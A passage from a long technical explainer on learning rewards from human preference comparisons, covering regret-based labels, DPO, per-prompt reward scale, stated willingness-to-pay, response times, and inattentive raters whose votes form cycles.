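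But the estimated advantages may all be off by the same constant, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between fragments of equal length. A trip from the kitchen to the hall and back takes two steps and has a total advantage of −2, so if every estimate is too high by more than 1, the robot will again shuttle back and forth forever. If the estimates are too low, every such loop loses reward, and the agent will end the task even when it should carry on.

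An agent can avoid this problem by skipping reinforcement learning and choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, since adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. Across 1,080 simulated runs, the two ways of using the advantage performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward predicted which would do better. Adding dummy steps after the end of the task brought the best action's learned value closer to 0, but some error remained.

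The same reasoning gives a different account of chatbot training. Developers usually treat each answer as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though the conversation continues. If the raters' labels reflect regret, the learned score is already an advantage and takes the rest of the conversation into account. Knox and colleagues point out that the program would be the same under either interpretation. They also warn against concluding that the return model is safe to use, because the bias towards or against ending a task often remains.

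In the simulated van grids, fitting the regret model to return-based labels gave worse policies than fitting the return model to regret-based labels. So a designer who doesn't know how the raters judge has some reason to keep the simpler return model, as long as the data determine the constant.

### Learning a policy without learning a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret model to train a policy directly. Their method relies on a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for being unpredictable, with a weight α. In this version, the optimal policy π satisfies

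advantage of a in s = α · log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The learner can therefore replace each advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a probability. Only the policy is left to fit.

Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and the current policy takes the two actions in fragment A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and those in fragment B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.12, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12), or about 0.86. If the rater prefers B, training makes the actions in B more likely relative to those in A. The unknown constant doesn't matter here, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

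Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy when given unlimited regret-based labels. With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no fragment. The method therefore gives the rejected fragment less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks, and a program labeled the comparisons by regret. The competing method learned a reward first and then a policy. When the policy received sensor readings and each fragment appeared in only one comparison, Contrastive Preference Learning did better in five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of labels, the two methods performed about equally, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters.

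These tests show that the method works if labels follow regret. Only a smaller experiment used labels from people. Hejna and colleagues had 100 or 500 human labels for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. They first trained a model to imitate the rater, then used it to label more pairs. On one hopping dataset, the new method scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the method that learns a reward first, but on one walking dataset it scored 48.3 against 71.6. They suspect that the walking labels did not follow regret, because the labels came from a single person applying rules planned in advance.

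Because the method skips the reward, it produces only a policy for the environment where the labels were collected. If the robot later has to work in a different one, there is no separate reward on which to retrain it. The method also requires the rater's discount factor. The method is still in use, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on it.

### Teaching raters to follow the model

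Designers can try to get raters to judge clips the way the preference model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this on the van task. They showed some raters the return or regret of each clip, trained others to calculate one of the two, and changed only the question for a third group. They also trained people on the van task and then had them judge clips of a spaceship, where the rewards were different.

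The table gives the share of labels that agree with an error-free version of each model. The first number in each pair is for a control group, and the second is for raters whom the experimenters steered towards that model.

| Method | Agreement with return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% / 75.3% | 55.9% / 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% / 75.5% | 68.8% / 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% / 86.3% | 72.9% / 72.6% |
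| Changing the question | 54.8% / 65.2% | 69.9% / 68.7% |

The control groups' labels agreed more with regret than with return in all four experiments, which supports the original finding. This also explains why steering raters towards return had more effect, since agreement with return had more room to increase. On a scale from 1 to 7, trained raters' average rating of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for return.

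Showing the numbers is impractical because it requires knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training is feasible, but the regret training did not carry over to the spaceship task. The raters in that group found it harder to focus and rated their own calculations as less accurate, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Changing the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels towards return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The significance tests compared individual labels, so they give little evidence of how much the effects would vary with other raters.

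Labels that follow the model more closely don't always produce a better reward. After return training, the return model still learned poorly because few of the randomly chosen pairs had clips that ended at different times. Adding 50 simulated labels on such pairs improved the results. But regret training led to better policies when the learner used the regret model, as did both versions of showing the numbers.

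Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people account for luck when they compare paths, which the original study had left open. They added tunnels that send the van to a random other tunnel, and asked a control group which path they preferred. Regret without luck agreed with 65.9% of the labels, and regret with luck agreed with 67.8%. With only ten raters, this difference is too small to show which version people use.

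It may sometimes be best to collect both kinds of judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where comparing returns shows that winning is better than losing, and comparing regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner with both kinds of labels could identify the best action now and would also have information about the separate outcomes, which it would need if the odds changed.

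## Comparing chatbot answers: how much better one answer is than another

When developers train a chatbot on comparisons, they usually treat a whole answer as a single step. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the task then ends. The learner no longer has to divide a return among many steps, but raters normally compare only answers to the same prompt. Their labels show which of two answers to a medical question is better, or which of two versions of a letter. If a change to the chatbot improves its medical answers but worsens its letters, the developer also needs to know the size of each effect.

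### A constant for each prompt

The hidden reward of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y). Adding any number c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the probability of any label, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this makes a reward model's zero point arbitrary for each prompt. An answer that scores 7 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another, so a developer can't set one threshold below which all answers are bad.

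The constants don't affect which answer to a prompt is best or which chatbot is better on average. Suppose chatbot A's answers have rewards of 4 on the medical prompt and 1 on the letter, and chatbot B's have 1 and 3. The averages are 2.5 and 2. If we add 10 to the reward of every answer to the medical prompt, the averages become 7.5 and 7, and A still leads by 0.5. A constant misled the tea robot because the robot could collect it more often by taking more steps. Here every chatbot answers the same prompts, so they all collect the same constants. The constants would matter if training added up rewards over a whole conversation, because a chatbot could then gain or lose reward by keeping the user talking.

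Developers usually also penalise a chatbot for moving away from the model they started with. If π₀ is the starting model and α is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α).

Adding c(x) multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, relies on this. It writes the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the probabilities that the new and old models give them, and puts that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown constant cancels in the subtraction, and the developer doesn't have to fit a separate reward model.

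### A scale for each prompt

Unlike the constants, differences in sharpness between prompts cause a problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives a Bradley–Terry model in which the amount of noise depends on the prompt. The log-odds are β(x) · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)], and the labels determine only this product. The trade-off between β and the scale of the rewards was harmless when β was the same everywhere, but now it arises separately for each prompt.

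*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a numerical example of this trade-off. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in return. If a rater was right about a pair 90% of the time, either change lowers that rate to 75%. A learner that observes the 75% can't distinguish between answers that are close in quality and a prompt that is hard to judge.

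Suppose raters prefer chatbot A's medical answer 88% of the time and chatbot B's letter 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 3, and dividing them by β gives the differences in reward. If β is 1 for both prompts, A is better by 2 on the medical question and worse by 3 on the letter, so B is the better chatbot overall. But the raters aren't doctors, and their β on the medical question may be only 0.25. In that case A's medical answer is better by 8, and A is the better chatbot overall. Even unlimited labels couldn't settle which chatbot is better, because both accounts would fit them perfectly.

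β probably varies from prompt to prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that chatbot datasets mix queries from different domains, some harder to evaluate than others, and compares fitting one Bradley–Terry model to them with using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also drops the assumption that raters are equally reliable in every context. Economists have a similar problem with differences between people. According to Hess and Train (2017), if some people's choices respond more strongly to every feature, economists can't use the data to tell this apart from the other ways in which people differ.

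To measure β, a learner needs pairs whose difference in reward it already knows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a calibration reward function. If β differs for every prompt, the learner needs such a pair for each one, unless the designer can assume something about how β varies.

The scale of a prompt's rewards doesn't change which answer is best, so it wouldn't matter if a chatbot could give the best answer to every prompt. In practice, training has to make trade-offs, partly because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and α = 1, a learned difference of 2 raises the better answer to 88%, and a learned difference of 8 raises it to 99.97%. The scale therefore affects how much training changes the model's answers to each prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and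 Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended up higher than at the start.

### Why an order within each prompt is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available chatbot if its only data is which answer is better for each prompt. In their example, chatbot A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Chatbot B improves spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall.

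Two chatbots and two prompts, a medical question and a request for a letter, are enough for the proof. Chatbot A answers the medical question better, and chatbot B writes the better letter. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about medicine and the other about letters, so they need different chatbots. Their labels are identical, so any method trained on the labels must give both developers the same chatbot. The labels therefore fail the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues.

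Whitfill and Slocum also work out exactly which changes to the reward are harmless. Two rewards rank all possible chatbots alike if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is positive and the same for every prompt. The constant b may differ between prompts, but the scale a may not. They assume that a chatbot's value is a sum over prompts, which follows from the standard axioms of expected utility. The preferences in question are those of a single developer, so the theorem is not about disagreement between people.

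The theorem assumes that asking the same question again would produce the same label, so there are no frequencies to learn from. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that the learner can infer how much better one option is from a Bradley–Terry rater's mistakes. If raters made Bradley–Terry mistakes with the same sharpness on every prompt, unlimited labels would determine all differences within prompts up to one common factor, which is enough to rank chatbots correctly.

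### Whether choice frequencies track importance

Whitfill and Slocum give several reasons why the mistakes in real data don't show how much better one answer is than another. One is that datasets typically contain only one label for each pair of answers, which can't show whether raters would choose the same answer 60% or 99% of the time.

Even an exact preference frequency may not measure how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so a Bradley–Terry learner treats the two improvements as equally large. In the model's terms, raters are much more sensitive to a given difference in quality when it concerns spelling than when it concerns medicine. More labels would not help,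 because the problem is the scale of each prompt.

They also found that the amounts people would pay for better answers don't follow the bell-shaped logistic curve that, in their view, the Bradley–Terry model implies. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise when raters judge the same pair repeatedly. It doesn't restrict how the true differences vary from one pair to another, and amounts collected for thousands of different pairs reflect both the noise and those differences.

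The usual reply to the shortage of labels is that a single reward network has to fit all the pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains how this helps. If each pair had its own parameters, one label would push the learned difference towards infinity. A network that gives similar answers similar scores can instead use many pairs with one label each to estimate how often raters prefer one kind of answer to another. For example, if raters prefer the answer that admits uncertainty in 80 of 100 similar pairs, the network learns log-odds of about 1.4 for that feature. In simulations with known rewards and only 50 comparisons, the sizes of the differences learned by ordinary Bradley–Terry training correlated at about 0.5 with the true sizes.

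So pooling recovers some information from single labels about how much better one answer is than another. But for medical prompts it still recovers only the product of the raters' sharpness and the difference in reward, and even a perfect estimate of that product isn't enough to work out either factor. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels can't be used to compare the scores of poems with those of code.

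Raters could compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this and argues that it makes labels more accurate, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward. If sharpness were the same in all such comparisons, they would also put the prompts on a common scale. However, it is hard to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre proof. It is more natural to ask whether the rater would rather have the correct medical answer and the clumsy letter, or the wrong medical answer and the elegant letter. One error-free label would show which of the two improvements the rater values more. But with thousands of prompts, there are far too many combinations to ask about, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide which of two whole chatbots they prefer.

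### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters for a number, the most they would be willing to pay to get the better answer in place of the worse one. Money provides a unit that means the same on every prompt. An improvement worth $5 is worth as much as five improvements worth $1, whereas a step on a five-point scale has no fixed size. If w is the stated amount for replacing answer y with answer y′, the learner minimises the squared error

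(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

A reward learned from dollar amounts provably ranks all chatbots correctly if the amounts accurately state how much better one answer is than the other, for every pair of answers to every prompt. The proof assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to the rater.

They hired five raters, some undergraduates and others freelancers who had labelled chatbot answers before, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots, and from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The raters said that stating an amount made each comparison only 6–10% slower. They gave one of the highest values, 6.34, to a full answer to a question about data structures over one that contained only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". They gave 0.13 to the more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family.

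To test whether the amounts contain information that ordinary labels lack, they trained one model on the labels with DPO and another on the amounts with a version of DPO that uses the squared error above. On held-out pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting the stated amounts was 55.92% lower than the first's. This shows that the amounts are not just noise and that Bradley–Terry scores are a poor substitute for them. The amounts may still measure importance incorrectly, because the second model was trained on the same kind of number it was tested on.

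A small experiment comes closer to the real question. Raters judged two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that they could also say which chatbot they preferred overall. Each training method then chose how to mix the two. Training on amounts gave more weight to the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. In those, training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3% of the time. (Both could be right if the rater had no preference.)

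In a simulation, an existing reward model served as the hidden reward. Training on the exact difference between two answers' scores led to an average reward 50% higher than training only on which answer scored higher, and 2,000 training steps with the differences beat more than 14,000 without them. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks showed that exact numbers don't always help. The simulation's numbers also contained no errors, and errors are the main worry when people estimate how much better one answer is.

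The last experiment used the human data to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked a held-out pair correctly.

| Test | Trained on labels | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
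| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the theory, in that training on amounts didn't get more pairs right but did better on the important ones and worse on style. But both models were close to guessing on the full set, and both lost to GPT-4 nearly every time. The size of the effect depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, training on amounts got 65.0% of all pairs right and training on labels got 50.0%. With a stronger one, both got 34.0%. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two kinds of training made almost no difference.

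Stated amounts also have errors. No rater paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics finding that stated and real payments are not very different, but that research concerns goods people might buy for themselves, not answers to a stranger's question. Only one rater valued each training pair, and on a small set that several raters judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. Some raters gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which would hide a real difference if one rater got more of the serious cases. A rater who doesn't notice that medical advice is dangerous will put a low price on correcting it.

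Still, other evidence suggests that numerical ratings can be useful despite such errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared ratings and preferences collected for the same chatbot answers. Across a range of base models, reward models trained on the ratings did much better than those trained on the preferences. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the preference data did not include pairs that raters couldn't tell apart.

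Khorasani and colleagues use stated strengths to address the scale of each prompt. They convert each strength into a margin m, the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. The number that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula is then (difference in reward − m)/q, where q is the prompt's noise scale. Known margins sometimes make it possible to find q. Suppose a prompt has answers A, B and C, and the margins for A over B, B over C and A over C are all 1. If we add the numbers for A over B and B over C and subtract the one for A over C, the unknown rewards cancel and −1/q remains. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would also cancel and q would stay unknown.

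A single pair can never determine q, and most prompts in their data have only one. They therefore train a network to predict q from features of the prompt. This shares information between prompts but doesn't guarantee that the estimate matches the true noise. They prove that differences in how much answer length varies can alone produce different estimates of q, and their best method corrects for length. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 800 test prompts, that method beat DPO 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when q was the same for every prompt. The judge was another reward model, so the gain may partly reflect that model's biases, and each result comes from a single training run.

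### Response times and agreement between raters

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer takes effort, so Kaufmann and colleagues tried to infer the strength from response times, which annotation software can record anyway. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are generally faster than others, and long answers take longer to read, so two decisions that each take two seconds can reflect preferences of different strengths.

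The ResponseRank method compares response times only within a group, such as the judgements of one rater. It ranks the comparisons in the group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward network to give the faster ones larger differences in reward. The loss treats the ranking as a series of draws, in which the chance of drawing a comparison next is proportional to the exponential of its learned difference. The ranking always ends with a dummy item whose difference is 0, which pushes the network to score the preferred answer higher in every pair.

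Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds to compare one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds to compare another. If the network's differences for these pairs are 1.7 and 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is 0.67 × 0.62, or about 0.42. If the differences are swapped, the probability is 0.17. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives both versions the same probability because it ignores the times. The two methods are identical when a group contains only one comparison.

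In simulations where each group had its own typical speed, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry results. The correlation between learned and true sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.68 when the response times were fairly clean, but only from 0.50 to 0.56 in a noisier simulation based on a psychological model of decision-making. Ranking all response times together, instead of within groups, gave worse results than ignoring them.

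Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged chatbot answers, with four judgements for each pair. Training on real response times performed poorly, possibly because the workers also had to fill in reasons and ratings, which obscured how long the choice itself had taken. The workers had also marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those marks raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

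The best signal was how many of the four workers agreed. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each of those pairs needed four judgements. Agreement is also a choice frequency measured on four people, so the objection to the Bradley–Terry model applies here too. All four workers would agree about an obvious spelling mistake, even if it mattered little. Response times probably have the same weakness, because people spot a spelling mistake faster than a subtle medical error.

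RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model recognises the better answer, so the gain doesn't show that the model weighs prompts against each other correctly. Even a perfect ranking of strengths might not be enough to do so. For example, it could show that the medical correction matters more than either improvement in style, but not whether it matters more than both together. A ranking with enough improvements of intermediate size could show this too, much as more varied trajectories narrowed the range of weights for the delivery robot.

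## Raters who find some pairs harder than others: when no single reward fits

When sharpness differs only from prompt to prompt, a Bradley–Terry model can still fit every label, because all the answers to one prompt share a scale. But some pairs of answers to the same prompt may also be harder to compare than others. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug and gets three answers. A is correct and complete but technical, so it takes effort to check. B is in plain language but leaves out a minor side effect. C is also in plain language but contains an obvious mistake. Most raters will see at once that B is better than C, but anyone comparing A with B or C may be close to guessing.

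Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies raters like these. The log-odds of preferring one answer to another are

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in hidden reward, as a rater would see it after thinking everything through. The sharpness β and the bias η can both vary from pair to pair. The bias pushes the rater towards one answer whatever its reward, for example because it is longer or appears first.

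The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. If κ measures the effort needed to get information about a pair, a rater who makes the best trade-off has a sharpness of 1/κ, so they judge pairs that take more effort less reliably. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula, but the formula follows exactly from the theory only under further conditions.

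An even split of labels can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better and the raters didn't notice. A Bradley–Terry learner always assigns them equal reward. This is dangerous if the worse answer is, say, fluent but contains a false claim.

### The sum around a cycle

There is a simple test of whether any reward fits the labels. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B, so that L(B, A) = −L(A, B). In a Bradley–Terry model these log-odds are a difference between two scores, r(A) − r(B). If we go from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to

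[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero, and the same holds for longer cycles. If the log-odds around some cycle don't sum to zero, no reward can fit them.

Xing also proves the converse, that a reward exists if every cycle sums to zero. The proof assumes that a chain of compared pairs connects any two answers and that no preference is certain. We choose any answer Z and give it a score of 0. We then score each other answer A by adding up the log-odds along a path of compared pairs from A to Z. Every path from A to Z gives the same sum, because going by one path and returning by another makes a round trip, which we can break into cycles that each sum to zero.

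For any compared pair A and B, one path from A to Z goes to B first and then follows B's path. Its sum, L(A, B) + r(B), must equal r(A), so r(A) − r(B) = L(A, B), as the model requires. Choosing a different Z only shifts all the scores by the same constant.

If every pair has the same sharpness and no bias, the test succeeds and the scores are the hidden rewards times β. But the test can also succeed when the scores are wrong. Suppose β = 1 and raters always add 1.5 to the score of a long answer. They then favor a long answer with a reward of 0 over a short one with a reward of 1, by log-odds of 0.5. The bonus depends only on the answer, not on the pair, so it cancels around every cycle. A Bradley–Terry model therefore fits these labels perfectly while overrating long answers by 1.5 relative to short ones.

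### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

When sharpness varies from pair to pair, the cycle condition usually fails. In an example from Xing, three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there is no bias, and raters compare each pair equally often. The table uses a moderate level of sharpness.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Sharpness β | Log-odds | Raters prefer the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
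|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. They would sum to zero if a single reward fit, so none does. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A.

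We can see why by counting wins. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the number of wins the model predicts for that answer minus the number it has in the data. Training stops when the two are equal for every answer. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times and C wins 40 + 12 = 52 times. Since the answers all appear equally often, the one with the most wins gets the highest score. B has the most because raters easily see that it is better than C. More labels would only make the learner more certain that B is best.

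### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues' result about the expected loss, described at the start, applies whenever no reward reproduces the true preference probabilities. Training then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions have the smallest average divergence from those probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the designers chose to compare, as well as on the raters.

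In the example, suppose raters compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs. The fitted scores become 1.09, 1.00 and 0, which is the correct order, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The order switches when they compare A with B about 1.4 times as often.

If nobody compares A with B, the fitted scores get worse: A scores 0.4 and B scores 2.0, a much larger lead for B than before. Yet these scores reproduce all the remaining preference probabilities exactly, because without that pair the data contain no cycle. A perfect fit may therefore just mean that the dataset has too few comparisons to reveal the problem.

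Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model is certain to fit if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset are statistically independent. Suppose the preferred answer is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rejected answer is A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The dataset then contains "A preferred to B" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and "B preferred to A" with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 71% of their comparisons. Each answer's score is log(p/q), where p is its probability of being the preferred answer and q is its probability of being the rejected one. The scores are log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 for A, 0 for B and −0.92 for C, and they reproduce the win probabilities for all three pairs.

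A Bradley–Terry model can also fit a dataset that breaks this condition. In that case, there is always another dataset that meets the condition and has the same preference probabilities.

Designers can satisfy the condition by drawing preferred answers from one source and rejected answers from another, such as a strong chatbot and a weak one. This guarantees that some score fits, but the score measures how much more typical an answer is of the strong chatbot than of the weak one. If the strong chatbot writes longer answers, length will raise the score.

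### Why a better model is not enough

One might hope to fix the wrong ranking with a model that gives each pair its own sharpness and bias. Xing proves that the labels can't determine these quantities. Take any rewards v whatsoever, choose any sharpness β for each pair, and set the bias to

η = L(A, B) − β · (v(A) − v(B)).

The model then reproduces the labels exactly. In the example, we could claim that C is the best answer, with a reward of 2, and A is the worst, with a reward of 0. If β = 1 for every pair, biases of 1.4 towards A over B, 2.4 towards A over C and 3 towards B over C explain all the data. Neither unlimited labels nor a larger network can rule this out. A Bayesian learner would keep its prior beliefs about these alternatives.

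If there is no bias (η = 0) and every β is positive, the majority is always right, so the learner can rank A, B and C correctly by following the majority on each pair instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model. But it can't tell how much better one answer is than another. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0, with sharpness values of about 0.04, 0.04 and 2, would fit as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The frequency of mistakes contains no information about the size of differences, so the learner can infer only what it could from error-free labels. It would again be unable to choose between the safe and risky actions from earlier.

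Pairs with low sharpness also need many more labels. Suppose a learner must determine whether an answer is better by 1 or worse by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1. The number grows with 1/β², and at β = 0 no number is enough. A learner that selects pairs with nearly even votes because they seem the most informative may therefore spend its labeling budget on pairs that raters can't judge.

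### Cycles in votes on chatbots

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. The dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes. This left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing measured the cycles by subtracting the part of the log-odds that a set of scores can best explain. The remainder was 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds and weighted by votes. Some of this would appear by chance even if a Bradley–Terry model were true, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting one. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and only about one in 125 had a share of at least 4.2%.

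The best single set of scores fits the votes closely but not exactly. The misfit raises the average loss by only about 0.002, compared with 0.04 for the answers A, B and C, and part of that 0.002 is due to chance. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot, the misfit was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The votes don't show what causes the cycles. They come from many prompts and voters, and chatbots that do well with one group may do badly with another. This could create cycles even if every voter were fully attentive. The lack of large cycles also doesn't prove that voters judge well, because this test wouldn't detect a taste for long answers.

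*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a statistical model, so a program can estimate the scores and the cycles together. But removing the cycles doesn't recover the hidden reward. For answers A, B and C, the remaining scores still rank B above A.

### Measuring how long people decide and where they look

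Observing sharpness directly requires comparisons with a known right answer. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) collected such comparisons in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*. They showed 25 people a tilted target line and then, in each trial, two other lines. Participants picked the line whose angle was closer to the target's, taking as long as they liked, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person made 1,344 choices over four days and earned a dollar for every correct choice in a random sample.

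Xing reanalysed 31,854 of these choices. Sharpness ranged sixfold across people, from 0.45 to 2.70 per 5-degree step. When one line was one step closer to the target, the least sharp person would pick it about 61% of the time and the sharpest about 94%. If such people label different pairs in a dataset that doesn't record who they are, sharpness will appear to vary from pair to pair.

Response times gave information about the size of the difference between two lines, while single labels gave barely any. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the two lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label gave 0.33 bits about which line was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits from the response time.

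Gaze acted like the bias η. With the difference held fixed, the log-odds of choosing a line were 0.91 higher when people looked at it for one second longer than at the other, almost as large an increase as from a real advantage of one step. People may look longer at a line because they are already inclined to choose it, but a second experiment by Tavares and colleagues suggests that gaze also influences the choice. They covertly steered 20 people to look longer at a randomly selected line, and choices shifted as their model of attention predicted.

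These results show that sharpness and bias vary as Xing assumes, at least for tilted lines. They are weaker evidence that response times would reveal a difference that raters overlook. In this task, hard pairs were hard because the lines were nearly equally close to the target. No pair had a large difference that was difficult to see, so the experiment couldn't test whether people respond differently to such pairs.

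### Extra data and assumptions that help

The simplest assumption is that sharpness depends on the rater and not on the pair. Then, if the dataset records who gave each label and there is no bias, each rater's log-odds pass the cycle test, and their labels identify reward differences up to that rater's scale. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) makes a related assumption, that each rater has a fixed probability of following the Bradley–Terry model and otherwise answers at random.

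When sharpness is the same for everyone, the learner can separate it from the reward by fixing the reward's scale. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of features with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the learner estimates coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 for two features from the labels, the sharpness is their sum, 2, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. This works only if the comparisons vary enough to determine each coefficient. The learner can't do this calculation when every pair has its own sharpness.

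Some kinds of bias are easy to remove. If raters favour whichever answer they see first, designers can cancel the bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds. This doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

Sometimes groups of raters want different things, and the dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify such hidden groups. The learner needs rankings of at least three answers.

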